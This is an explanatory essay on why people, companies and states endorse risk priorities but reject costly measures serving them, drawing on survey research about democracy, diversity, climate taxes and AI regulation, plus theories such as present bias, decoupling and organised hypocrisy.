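# Why Actors Endorse Risk Priorities but Reject the Costly Measures That Would Serve Them

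## What does it mean to endorse a priority and reject a measure?

The principle-implementation gap ("the gap" for short) is the difference between support for a general goal and support for a specific measure that would serve it. The term comes from research on racial attitudes. Dixon, Durrheim and Thomae (2017), in *The principle-implementation gap in attitudes towards racial inequality*, describe white Americans who accept equality as an ideal but reject interventions meant to achieve it. Other scholars call it the "principle-policy gap". Surveys on climate policy show a similar pattern. Governments and companies also often agree that a danger deserves priority, then reject a particular way of reducing it that would require them to give something up.

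A much-cited early case concerns democracy. Many political theorists of the 1950s held that a democracy needs near-universal agreement on its basic rules, and Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, tested whether Americans had it. They sampled a random one per cent of registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor in Michigan and Tallahassee in Florida. Both towns had more educated people than most, which should have favoured agreement. Interviewers read the voters two sets of statements.

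Five of the statements were abstract principles, such as that democracy is the best form of government, that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, and that a minority should be free to criticise majority decisions. Agreement ranged from 94.7 to 98.0 per cent. The other ten applied these principles to cases, such as whether only taxpayers should vote in a city referendum on tax-funded projects, whether a Communist could give a speech in the city or take office as mayor after winning an election, and whether a Black resident could run for mayor. None of the ten reached 90 per cent agreement, and on six of them responses in the two cities were closer to an even split than to unanimity. Majorities contradicted the principle on four statements in Ann Arbor and six in Tallahassee. Education narrowed the gap between principles and cases but did not close it. Among the highly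 educated, 75.8 per cent in Ann Arbor and 81.5 per cent in Tallahassee wanted to keep non-taxpayers out of the referendum.

The wording probably accounts for some of this. A democrat would say yes to all five abstract statements but no to six of the ten specific ones, so a respondent who tends to say yes to interviewers would look democratic on the abstract statements and undemocratic on most of the specific ones. That habit cannot explain everything, because majorities in both cities also rejected a medical association's right to get doctors to vote as a bloc, where the democratic answer was yes. Femia (1979), in *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed*, was harsher, calling the questionnaire carelessly constructed and based on a narrow, unhistorical idea of democracy.

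Agreement with the abstract statements also looks less unanimous than it did in 1960. When UMass Lowell asked American adults about two of them decades later, 75 per cent agreed that majority vote should decide who holds public office. Only 62 per cent agreed that people in the minority should be free to try to win majority support, and 29 per cent were uncertain. Giving respondents the option to answer "uncertain" may explain part of the drop. The gap between support for a general principle and support for its specific application has held up better. In June 2024 Mchangama and Geer asked 1,000 Americans the same free-speech questions that pollsters had asked in 1939. In both years the vast majority agreed that democracy requires freedom of speech, but only about half agreed that anybody should be free to speak on any subject at any time.

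All of these results compare one set of stated views with another. People's actions can differ from both, sometimes for the better. In Tallahassee, 42.0 per cent of respondents told Prothro and Grigg that a Black person should not run for mayor, but a Black candidate had campaigned for that office a few months earlier, and white residents had made no effort to obstruct the campaign.

### Priorities, measures and who pays

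To call something a priority is to rank it above some other things, usually without saying which things or by how much. When the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, they took on no particular duty.

A measure is a specific action or rule that places an identifiable burden on someone. For example, a tax of 50 dollars on each tonne of carbon dioxide, paid by drivers and factory owners, is a measure that serves the goal of cutting emissions. The burden need not be financial. In the referendum question, taxpayers would have had to let other people help decide how the city spent their taxes. People who endorse a measure don't always bear its burden, and when they don't, their support in a survey is weak evidence of what those who would bear it will accept.

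Some psychologists think that cost alone can produce the gap, with no change of heart between the general question and the specific one. Kaiser and Wilson (2019), in *The Campbell Paradigm as a Behavior-Predictive Reinterpretation of the Classical Tripartite Model*, develop an idea of the psychologist Donald Campbell, who proposed arranging all the acts that express an attitude in order of difficulty. Ticking a box on a survey sits near the bottom. For someone who cares about the environment, recycling comes a little higher and giving up the car much higher. The strength of the attitude is then how far up the list a person will go. They express this with the Rasch model, a standard tool for scoring tests, in which the probability *p* that a person performs an act depends on the strength of the attitude (θ) minus the difficulty of the act (δ):

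ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = θ − δ

Suppose everyone in a group has the same attitude, θ = 1. If agreeing with a general statement has a difficulty of −2 and accepting a costly measure has a difficulty of 2, about 95 per cent will agree with the statement and about 27 per cent will accept the measure. This gap arises even though nobody is lying and everyone cares equally about the goal.

The model requires acts to have roughly the same order of difficulty for everyone, so a population in which many people did the hard things but refused the easy ones would refute it. Kaiser and Wilson tried the method on data from the 1984 US presidential election. Using what people had said beforehand about Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale, they could tell the two candidates' voters apart 88 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent without that information. So stated attitudes help predict what people will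 do. But voting takes little effort, and the result doesn't show how the same people would respond to an act that demanded much more of them.

### Why the gap alone does not prove hypocrisy

A goal justifies a measure only if the measure works, its benefit is worth what people give up for it, no less burdensome measure would do as well, and the burden falls on the right people. Someone who denies any of these conditions can reject the measure and keep the goal without contradiction. Advocates also often propose measures that exclude each other, such as a carbon tax and a cap on emissions that would replace it. Nobody can accept both, so caring about the climate cannot oblige anyone to accept every measure proposed in its name.

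Prothro and Grigg had a stronger case than most because one of their principles was universal. If every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy, then citizens who pay no tax should have a vote in the referendum. But a respondent who accepts the principle and would deny them the vote has to give up only one of those answers. The respondent could reply that "every citizen" was too sweeping, and Prothro and Grigg themselves allow that restricting the vote might be good policy. They also suspected that people who refused Communists a platform were expressing dislike of Communists rather than opposition to free speech as such. A person can sincerely hold a principle without having thought about how it applies in difficult cases.

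A statement of priority such as "This risk should be a global priority" is not a universal rule, and it does not logically commit anyone to a particular tax, treaty or pause. Whether refusing such a measure is reasonable depends on further premises, which are mostly about fact and fairness.

### Public goods, cheap talk and commitment

Many of these goals are public goods, meaning benefits that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped pay for them. Suppose ten towns share a polluted lake. A treatment plant costs a town 4 million dollars and brings each of the ten towns a benefit worth 1 million. A town that builds alone loses 3 million. If all ten build, each gains 6 million. But if the other nine build anyway, the tenth town gains 9 million by staying out and only 6 million by joining. Staying out is called free riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving its cost to others.

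A self-interested town can therefore want a clean lake, refuse to build a plant by itself, and vote for a rule that makes all ten towns build one, without contradicting itself. It will also be tempted to break that rule if nobody checks.

The mayor loses nothing by endorsing the clean lake, or by going back on the endorsement later. Economists call such a statement cheap talk. Cheap talk is often true, but an insincere speaker could say the same thing, so it does little to show whether the speaker is sincere. A promise is a commitment only to the extent that breaking it brings a penalty. The mayor would be making a commitment by putting 4 million dollars in a fund that the town forfeits unless it builds.

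### Four explanations, and how to tell them apart

**Disagreement about the measure.** The endorser wants the goal but doubts that this measure would reach it, or thinks the wrong people would pay. If so, the objection should be specific and stay the same over time. The endorser should accept another measure of similar cost that has better evidence behind it or divides the cost more fairly, and learning that others have signed up to the original should not change the endorser's mind. But people who would have to pay have a reason to find the evidence weak, so a useful check is whether people who have the same information but would not have to pay share the doubt.

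A **conditional cooperator** will accept the burden of a measure if enough others do too. Such an actor refuses to go alone, can say in advance how many others would be enough, and accepts the measure once a rule binds them. The actor should also care a good deal about verification, the means by which others can check that a promise is being kept. A free rider also declines to go first, but stays out even after others have acted if participation is still voluntary, whereas a conditional cooperator joins at that point.

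Researchers dispute how much real-world refusal fits this pattern. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with policymakers on climate change and found the evidence for free riding weak given how influential the theory is. They put more weight on fights over who wins and loses from climate policy. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, single out two predictions that Aklin and Mildenberger attach to the free-riding view: that countries match one another's policies, and that nobody acts without an agreement. The second seems too strict a test. If a single plant were worth 5 million dollars to one of the ten towns, that town would build it whatever the others did, and its neighbours could still be free riding.

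An actor with present bias or competing goals can sincerely endorse a priority and still let something else outweigh it when the time comes to act. Present bias means giving extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose a government counts everything after the current year at half its value, and a measure will cost 6 next year and bring 8 the year after. Today the government counts those as 3 and 4, so it agrees to the measure. Next year it counts the cost in full, 6 against 4, and backs out. One would expect an actor with present bias to agree readily to distant deadlines, ask to postpone each one as it approaches, and perhaps accept a rule now that limits its later choices.

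An endorser with competing goals accepts a measure when it requires giving up little of something else they value and refuses when it requires giving up a lot, whatever the date. For example, New America's *Democracy Hypocrisy* (2023) reports that a solid majority of the Trump and Biden supporters who rejected a strong leader unhindered by Congress and elections still thought their own preferred president would be justified in acting without explicit constitutional authority in several scenarios. Graham and Svolik's *Democracy in America?* models such voters, who value democratic principles but will give some of them up for a candidate who champions their party or interests.

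An insincere endorser never meant to bear a cost and endorsed the priority to protect its reputation or keep regulators away. We should expect it to raise a new objection when someone meets the stated one, refuse to say in advance what it would accept, support only versions of the measure that leave its conduct unchanged, and budget nothing for the priority. None of these signs is conclusive. An honest critic may also have several objections and raise them one at a time, so it is fairer to ask for all of them at the outset and see whether the list grows.

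It is circular to infer an attitude from an act and then explain the same act by that attitude, which Kaiser and Wilson discuss as a problem of measurement. For example, an observer might call a company insincere because it refused a measure, then say it refused because it was insincere. To explain the refusal this way, the observer needs other evidence that the company was insincere.

More than one explanation can apply to the same actor. A firm may sincerely doubt that a rule would work and also be glad to have a reason to reject it.

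### Citizens, companies and states

The explanations need adjusting for different kinds of actor. A citizen who answers a survey usually loses nothing by giving either answer. A company's competitors may gain from its restraint, and its owners can replace its managers. A state can impose burdens on its own citizens by law, but no higher authority can make it keep a promise to other states.

Even among citizens, it can be hard to tell who is being inconsistent. If 95 per cent of a sample endorse a principle and 55 per cent reject a measure, at least 50 per cent must have done both, but the remaining opponents may never have accepted the principle. If 90 per cent endorse a goal and 20 per cent reject the measure, as few as 10 per cent may have done both.

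Companies and states are also divided internally. A chief executive signs a statement while the product team works to a launch date, or an environment minister makes a pledge that the finance ministry then declines to fund. A group can even look inconsistent when none of its members is. Suppose a parliament has three equal parties. The first wants the goal and thinks the measure would work. The second wants the goal but thinks the measure would fail. The third thinks the measure would work but does not want the goal. Two of the three parties endorse the goal, two believe the measure would achieve it, and two vote against the measure. Asking whether parliament was sincere has no useful answer, but one can ask what would change the mind of the second party, whose votes decided the matter.

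## Does support fall when a specific measure and its price are named?

Support usually falls, though by very different amounts. In a global Gallup survey, the share of people willing to give up part of their income for the climate was 20 percentage points lower than the share who wanted their government to do more. In rich countries, carbon taxes do even worse. In American polls on AI, however, large majorities still want safety rules even if the rules slow the technology down. These differences partly reflect what people think of the measures and partly how pollsters write and score their questions.

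### Race and diversity

Rajasekar, Stewart and Hartmann (2024), in *Principle-Policy and Principle-Personal Gaps in Americans' Diversity Attitudes*, used a nationally representative survey of 2,521 Americans from early 2014 to estimate the gap between support for diversity in principle and support for policies that promote it. They measured each with five questions, combined into a scale from 0 to 15. The principle questions included how important it is to value racial diversity and to treat everyone equally. The policy questions included whether African Americans should receive special consideration in hiring and school admissions, and whether respondents supported affirmative action at universities.

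The average score was 12.06 for principle and 5.25 for policy. On average, white respondents scored 7.45 points higher on principle than on policy, Hispanic respondents 6.40 points higher and Black respondents 4.66 points higher. The gap averaged 8.02 points among strong Republicans and 5.77 among strong Democrats. The data are old, but *"Happy Talk" No More?* (2026), which compares them with a 2024 survey, reports that Americans as a whole are still quite positive about diversity in general.

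Researchers have argued for decades about why white Americans reject these policies. The University of Michigan's *White Opposition to Affirmative Action* (2000) reports that David Williams and James Jackson surveyed 1,139 adults in the Detroit area in 1995 and concluded that the major factor was racial prejudice, not conservatism. Paul Sniderman and Thomas Piazza, who wrote *The Scar of Race*, drew on national surveys and reported in City Journal's *The New Politics of Race* that four in five white Americans opposed affirmative action, but that prejudice played only a minor part.

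Much of this dispute is about how to measure prejudice. Many researchers use a scale of "racial resentment", which asks, for instance, whether Black Americans would be as well off as whites if they tried harder. Feldman and Huddy (2005), in *Racial Resentment and White Opposition to Race-Conscious Programs*, found that conservatives who score high on it tend to oppose race-conscious programmes whichever race benefits, and that their scores are only weakly linked to overt prejudice. Other critics argue that resentment and opinions on racial policy are the same attitude, which would make it circular to explain the opinions by the resentment. Roos, Hughes and Reichelmann responded by testing a rival model on five further samples.

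Asking opponents for their reasons doesn't settle the matter either. In *Racism, Ideology, and Affirmative Action Revisited*, Sidanius and Federico used a survey of Los Angeles adults to study white people's race-neutral objections to affirmative action. Race-neutral values explained only part of the support for these objections, and concerns about group dominance, including racism, explained some of the rest.

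The principle-policy gap probably has several causes. Rajasekar and colleagues measured prejudice by counting the social problems that a respondent blamed on minority groups. This index did not significantly predict the gap once they controlled for other attitudes, but the controls included feeling threatened by other racial groups, which may itself reflect prejudice. The 4.66-point gap among Black respondents is also hard to attribute to anti-Black prejudice or personal cost. These respondents may doubt that the policies work or think them unfair, or the questionnaire may produce a gap in almost anyone. If we treat 4.66 points as a baseline, prejudice, ideology and self-interest are left to explain about 2.8 points of the gap among white respondents.

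Dixon and colleagues object that the field has mostly studied white Americans and that prejudice-based explanations have come to dominate it. Studies of this kind also rarely ask respondents whether they think a policy would work, though climate researchers have asked that directly.

### Climate change

*Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Andre, Boneva and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of willingness to pay for climate action. Gallup surveyed 129,902 people in 125 countries for it in 2021 and 2022. Worldwide, 89 per cent wanted their government to do more about global warming, and 86 per cent thought people in their country should try to fight it. Interviewers also asked whether respondents would contribute 1 per cent of their household income every month, explaining that this meant one dollar in every hundred. Of those asked,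 69 per cent said yes, and another 6 per cent would give a smaller amount. Willingness was lower in the richest fifth of countries (62 per cent) than in the poorest fifth (78 per cent).

That question includes a price but no measure. It doesn't specify who would collect the money or how they would use it, so people who distrust carbon taxes could still say yes. In *Fighting Climate Change*, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2024) instead asked 40,680 people in 20 countries about particular policies. In each country, at least about three-quarters agreed that climate change is an important problem and that their country should fight it. Support for the policies varied far more, as the percentages below show.

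| Measure | Support in high-income countries | Support in middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidies for low-carbon technologies | 67 | 73 |
| Carbon tax that pays for environmental infrastructure | 63 | 75 |
| Green infrastructure programme | 58 | 78 |
| Ban on combustion-engine cars | 43 | 64 |
| Carbon tax with cash transfers | 37 | 59 |
| Tax on fossil fuels of $45 per tonne of carbon dioxide | 36 | 48 |
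| Tax that doubles the price of beef | 30 | 36 |

The middle-income figures are less reliable, because the online samples there contained too many educated city-dwellers.

People seem to dislike prices they can see. Taxpayers also fund subsidies, but they don't see that cost at the petrol pump or the butcher's. Visible prices can't fully explain support, though. A carbon tax that returns the money as cash costs a typical household less than one that spends it on infrastructure, yet the infrastructure version was 26 points more popular in high-income countries.

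Dechezleprêtre and colleagues then examined which beliefs were associated with support for three main policies (the car ban, the infrastructure programme and the carbon tax with cash transfers). Beliefs and personal characteristics together accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in support. The beliefs that the policies would cut emissions and that they would cut pollution together accounted for 24 per cent. Expecting one's own household to lose accounted for about 15 per cent, and expecting low-income earners to lose accounted for 8 per cent. Worry about climate change accounted for only about 4 per cent, probably because most respondents were already worried.

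These are correlations, and people who dislike a policy may convince themselves that it won't work. To test this, the researchers ran an extra survey of 1,000 people and paid some of the American respondents for accurate answers. The payment did not significantly change the link between beliefs and support.

Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which some respondents watched a video on the damage climate change would do to their country, and others watched one on how the three policies work and who would gain or lose from them. The video on damage made people more willing to donate and to sign a petition but hardly changed their views on policy, while the video on policies raised support for them. So at least part of the opposition in these countries came from doubts about the measures, and information could reduce that opposition.

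### Artificial intelligence

Americans express broad concern about AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

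Naming a drawback lowers support for AI rules much less than it lowers support for carbon taxes. In a September 2025 Gallup survey, 97 per cent of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, according to *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a digest from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports from the same survey that 80 per cent would keep the rules even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred to develop them as fast as possible with fewer rules.

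Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast, though, would hardly see slower development as a drawback, so to them the phrase "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" describes a second benefit.

Falling behind China is a better test, since many Americans care about it, though less than they care about control. In the October poll, slightly fewer than half rated competing with China as highly important. In a Politico poll, 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). However, an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters found majority support for stricter regulation even when the question suggested that it might give China the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters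 Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*).

The two polls may differ because "stricter regulation" sounds milder than "slowing down". Respondents may also not accept the premise that the United States has a lead to give up. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) found that 36 per cent of Americans thought China was already more advanced in AI, a larger share than thought the United States was ahead.

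None of these questions asks respondents to give up anything themselves, such as 1 per cent of their income or a cheaper service, so the answers are weak evidence that people would accept higher prices to get AI rules.

### Misjudging other people's support

Andre and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how many people out of 100 in their country would contribute 1 per cent of their income. The average guess was 43, but the actual figure was 69, and 81 per cent of respondents guessed too low. *Diversity and Inclusion Have Greater Support than Most Americans Think* (Isenberg and Brauer, 2024) reports a similar error in studies of 5,448 Americans. PsyPost's *Americans vastly underestimate public support for diversity and inclusion* reports that in the first two studies, people underestimated agreement with pro-diversity statements by about 27 points. Those who underestimated it more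 were also less inclined to behave inclusively or confront discrimination.

These errors could discourage conditional cooperators. In the climate survey, each extra point in a person's guess was associated with a 0.46-point higher chance that they would contribute. If that link were wholly causal, correcting a 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points, but it probably isn't, because people who would contribute may assume that others are like them.

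The pessimists may also be better at predicting behaviour than they seem. They underestimate how many people tell an interviewer they would pay, but no one had to hand over any money. If a third of those who said yes would not actually pay, the true share would be 46 per cent, close to the average guess.

### How much of the gap could the questions produce?

Researchers try to correct for people's tendency to agree with any statement by reversing the wording of some statements, but the correction is often incomplete. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, measures support for slowing AI with three statements rated from 1 to 7, one of which opposes regulation. Someone who strongly agrees with all three scores 7, 7 and, after reversal, 1, for an average of 5, which looks like mild support. The paper's three statements on banning advanced AI all favour a ban, so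 the same person scores 7. This tendency would make a ban look more popular relative to slowing AI, and so hide part of any drop in support between the two.

A tendency to agree with statements can't explain the diversity result. Rajasekar and colleagues used one agree-or-disagree statement on the principle scale and three on the policy scale, one of them worded against preferential treatment. A person who strongly agreed with every statement would score 1.5 points higher on each scale than someone who answered neutrally, so the gap between the scales would not change.

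Their scoring is a bigger problem. On two of the five policy questions, people with no opinion got 0 points, the same as opponents, while a neutral answer to one of the principle questions earned 1.5. Some supporters also got 2 points instead of 3 because of the reason they gave. Scoring both kinds of answer more generously would add at most 3 points to anyone's policy score, so the average gap of 6.8 would still be at least 3.8. The gap would also have been smaller with milder measures in place of contested policies such as preferential hiring.

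In the 20-country climate study, about a third of respondents neither supported nor opposed a typical policy, so 37 per cent support for a carbon tax does not mean that 63 per cent opposed it. Among people who took a side, most policies had majority support.

Hypothetical answers probably make the gap look smaller than it is, because people can say they would pay without having to do so. The answers are still somewhat informative. In an American sample, people who said they would contribute 1 per cent of their income gave 43 per cent more to a climate charity than other respondents when real money was at stake. In the 20-country study, 77 per cent of respondents in high-income countries agreed to donate part of a possible $100 lottery win, but any share counted and few could expect to win.

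The alternatives a survey offers can affect support more than naming a measure or its price. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, gave 1,007 likely voters forced choices. A ban on more powerful systems was chosen by 21 per cent when the alternative was mandatory safety standards and by 63 per cent when it was no regulation. That 42-point difference is larger than the fall from 97 to 80 per cent in the Gallup survey, so the wording of the choices could easily account for the whole apparent gap on AI. It could not account for the difference between the two carbon taxes, because respondents rated the same kind of tax on the same five-point scale and only the use of the money changed.

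## Why do people and organisations balk at what they agreed to?

The surveys described so far asked about a goal and a measure within minutes of each other. In ordinary life, months or years can pass between a promise and its first costs, and many promises fail in that time. Psychologists and economists explain this by how individuals judge distant costs, while people who study organisations look more at how agreements are written and who has to carry them out.

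### Thinking about distant events

Psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory holds that people judge distant events by their purpose and near ones by their practical details. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, illustrate it with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, a guest thinks about celebrating the couple's love, but by the day before, the guest is thinking about what to wear and how to get to the ceremony. By the same logic, someone could sincerely agree to a fuel tax that starts in five years, because it looks like a way to protect the climate, and sincerely oppose it a week before it starts, because it now looks like a higher bill at the petrol station.

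In a much-cited 1998 experiment, Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing 19 everyday things either tomorrow or next year, and to choose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. For locking a door, the choices were "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". Those who imagined next year chose the abstract description more often, a large difference of 0.92 standard deviations.

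In a project called CLIMR, Calderon and colleagues repeated this experiment and ran three similar ones with 11,775 participants at 78 laboratories. In the repeat of the 1998 study, people who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, compared with 9.09 for people who imagined tomorrow. That difference is 0.08 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the original. Imagining a distant place or an unlikely event made almost no difference. Imagining a very different person made people's descriptions less abstract, the opposite of the prediction, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for the abstract descriptions sounding nicer. None of the earlier experiments they examined was large enough to reliably detect an effect as small as the one they found for time.

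Another team reached a similar result when it repeated 20 published studies with samples 2.5 times the original size. Nineteen failed to replicate, according to *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a report to a conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science.

In *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, critics of CLIMR blame its small estimated effect of 0.08 on inattentive participants, faulty translations and weak ways of suggesting distance. They also report a reanalysis and a new study that both show an effect of time. About 17 per cent of CLIMR's participants failed a comprehension check on the instructions, but excluding them did not change the estimate. The effect of time on how abstractly people think may be real, but on this evidence it is much too small to explain why so many people abandon what they agreed to.

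CLIMR tested how people describe activities, not whether they support policies. People could still prefer burdens that start later for some other reason.

### When the cost falls due

Present bias is one such reason. In the standard model, which Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*, credit to the economist David Laibson, a person values a plan as

*U* = *u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + …)

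where *u*₀ is today's gain or loss and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are those of the next two years. The factor δ is ordinary discounting, which grows steadily with time. The factor β, which is less than 1, further reduces everything that isn't immediate.

The government in the earlier example, which halved the value of everything after the current year, had a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1. A person with the same values would agree today to a measure that costs 10 next year and brings 16 the year after, because it is worth 0.5 × (16 − 10) = +3 today. The person would back out when the cost falls due, because the measure is then worth 0.5 × 16 − 10 = −2.

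Present bias threatens only promises that are worth keeping by a modest margin. The person will agree in advance to a measure that costs 10 if it brings more than 10, but will go through with it only if it brings more than 20. A promise is also more likely to be kept if some of the benefit arrives early. If 5 of the 16 came in the same year as the cost, the measure would be worth 0.5 × 11 − 5 = +0.5 when the cost came due, and the person would go through with it.

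Milkman and colleagues review experiments that show this kind of reversal. In one from 1983, most people preferred 50 dollars now to 100 dollars in six months, but most preferred the 100 dollars when both payments were a year further off. These choices were hypothetical, and when the money is real, people may doubt that the experimenter will still pay in six months. Studies with other goods avoid that problem. In a 1999 experiment, participants who chose each of three rental films on the day picked more lowbrow ones than those who chose all three in advance.

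Gym membership comes closer to a broken promise. DellaVigna and Malmendier found that people regularly paid more for unlimited visits than they would have paid visit by visit. They may have overestimated how often they would go. But some may have known their own weakness and bought the membership to help them keep a promise to exercise.

Milkman and colleagues add that the choice with the greater long-term benefit isn't always better, since the immediate sacrifice can outweigh that benefit. Someone who backs out may also have learned since agreeing that the measure is more burdensome than expected. A change of mind is evidence of present bias only if nothing else relevant has changed.

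### Do people support measures that start later?

Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Future lock-in*, tested whether people are more willing to accept burdensome measures that start later. They first looked for measures that people felt they should support but didn't want to, such as raising fuel prices to cut pollution or limiting fishing, which would make seafood more expensive. Half the participants then read that a measure would start as soon as possible, and the other half read that it would start in the distant future, for example in two years. Support was higher when the start was later. The four studies had more than 900 participants in all, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Help People Do the Right Thing*.

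Rogers and Bazerman thought construal partly explained the result, because people who read about a distant price rise associated it more with cutting pollution than with paying more. CLIMR weakens that explanation but not the finding itself. However, the finding applies only to measures that people already felt they ought to support, so it is weak evidence about people who think a measure is unfair or won't work. It also concerns whether people agree to a measure, not whether they stick to it once it begins.

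The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the distant view deserves more trust. In *Beware Commitment*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that people evolved to speak idealistically about distant matters, which makes a good impression on others, and to act practically on near ones. His evolutionary story is speculative, but it raises a fair question about whether the person who agreed or the person who balked had the better judgement.

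A carbon tax experiment gives a clearer idea of how much delay matters. Silvi and Padilla Rosa (2023), in *A tragedy of the horizons?*, asked 1,000 US adults how they would vote in an imaginary national referendum on a carbon tax. The tax would start immediately, in three years or in six. Its target was either to halve emissions by 2030 or to reach carbon neutrality by 2050, and some versions returned the revenue to citizens as cash. Respondents also saw an estimate of what the tax would cost households with their income.

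Compared with an immediate start, delaying the tax by three years raised approval by 7 percentage points, and delaying it by six years raised approval by 9. This fits present bias, in which postponing a cost further makes little difference once it is no longer immediate. Respondents who had shown more impatience in a separate test, choosing between smaller sums sooner and larger ones later, were less likely to support the tax and more likely to favour a six-year delay.

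Present bias probably doesn't fully explain the preference for delay. A tax that starts in six years also spares people six years of payments, so even a perfectly patient voter might prefer it if the delay seemed to have no downside. When Silvi and Padilla Rosa raised the tax rate to make up for the lost time, respondents weighed the delay against the higher rate and no longer wanted to postpone the tax indefinitely. Returning the revenue as cash also removed the preference for delay, as the example above predicts, because some of the benefit then arrives with the cost.

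In other climate studies, people did not prefer delay. Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout asked more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, Germany and France about four ways of spreading the cost of climate policy over time, according to WashU's *Funding climate action policies* (2020), a university news article. People who put too much weight on the present should like a price that starts low and rises, but respondents preferred a constant one. Rinscheid, Pianta and Weber's *Fast track or Slo-Mo?* (2020) studied American views on phasing out fossil-fuel cars. Respondents preferred plans that would start by 2030 to later ones, the environmental magazine Ensia (2019) reported. People who associate a phase-out with cleaner air and don't expect to pay much for it have no reason to want it later. Delay probably increases support most when people expect to bear the burden themselves.

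People can also change their preferences without any delay. Milkman and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which participants would pay more for a consumer good such as a video recorder than for cleaner air when they considered each separately, but more for cleaner air when they compared the two. So people may reject a measure partly because they judge its price without thinking about what else they would spend the money on.

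### Agreements that leave the disagreement in place

People who seem to have gone back on an agreement sometimes never agreed on the point at issue. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorized agreements" for agreements among people who don't share the reasons behind them or don't agree about what follows. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how people with deep disagreements can still write a constitution together by agreeing on abstract phrases such as "equality under the law". One person may think that equality requires special help for disadvantaged groups, while another thinks that it forbids such help. When a law offering that help is proposed, the second person will oppose it without breaking the agreement.

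Diplomats leave wording vague on purpose. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United Nations Security Council passed Resolution 242, whose English text called for Israel to withdraw from "territories occupied in the recent conflict". It did not say "all territories" or "the territories". Israel read this as allowing it to keep some of the land, while Arab governments read it as requiring a full withdrawal. A text that settled the question would have lost the support of one side or the other.

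Vague wording gets an agreement signed and keeps the parties talking, but the original dispute returns when somebody has to act. Observers who compare the text with the parties' later actions will find a gap that the drafters knew about from the start.

Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, puts more weight on the reverse case, in which people accept a particular result but disagree about the principle. One councillor might vote for home insulation grants to cut emissions, and another, who doesn't care about the climate, to cut heating bills. A measure can therefore win more support than the goal it serves, so advocates don't always need agreement on the priority first.

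### Policies on paper and votes for show

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt policies because society expects a proper organisation to have them. The policies bring legitimacy and resources but may interfere with daily work, so organisations keep the two separate and avoid checking too closely whether they match, a practice called decoupling.

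A bank might adopt a policy against lending to heavy polluters, appoint a sustainability director and publish a yearly report. Its loan officers still earn bonuses for the amount they lend, and nobody checks their loans against the policy. The director may be sincere, but the bank can continue this way for years as long as investors and the public reward it for having the policy and don't inspect the loans.

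In *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989), the Swedish organisation theorist Nils Brunsson went further. He argued that an organisation facing demands it can't reconcile may satisfy some groups with what it says, others with what it decides and others with what it does, which he called organised hypocrisy. On this view, the bank's statement about polluters can make it easier to go on lending to them by calming critics. A stronger statement could therefore lead to less action, whereas under simple decoupling it would not affect action.

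Legislators face a similar temptation. David Mayhew's *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) analyses members of the US Congress as if they cared only about re-election. One activity it describes is position-taking, or publicly stating a view that voters will like. A single member out of 535 can rarely claim credit for cleaning a river, but can gain support by voting for clean rivers, whether or not the law works. Members then have little reason to fight over enforcement, and may prefer a law that states a worthy goal and leaves the unpopular details to an agency. Some surely want clean rivers too, but Mayhew argues that re-election alone gives them no reason to check the result.

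### Who pays for the pledge?

The part of an organisation that makes a promise may not control the money needed to keep it. Suppose a health ministry signs an international pledge to keep a stock of vaccines that costs 200 million dollars a year but is worth only 150 million to the country as a whole. The ministry signs because it gains standing abroad and expects the finance ministry to pay. The finance ministry refuses because the stock costs more than it is worth. Other governments see a country that broke its word, though each ministry did what made sense from its own position.

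If the health ministry had to pay for the vaccine stock from its own budget, it would weigh the stock against hospital wards and probably wouldn't sign, so the gap between promise and action would close because there was no promise. If the stock were worth 500 million, the ministry would be more likely to sign and then to buy the vaccines. Giving the signatory control of the budget should therefore lead to fewer promises, with a higher proportion kept, but not necessarily to more vaccines.

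Even a body that controls the money can approve a programme and decide separately whether to fund it. The US Congress usually passes one law to authorise a programme and another to fund it, so a member can vote to create a programme and later vote against paying for it.

### Which changes would close the gap?

The explanations differ on what would happen if the parties started a measure later, worded their promise more precisely, or gave whoever signs it control of the money.

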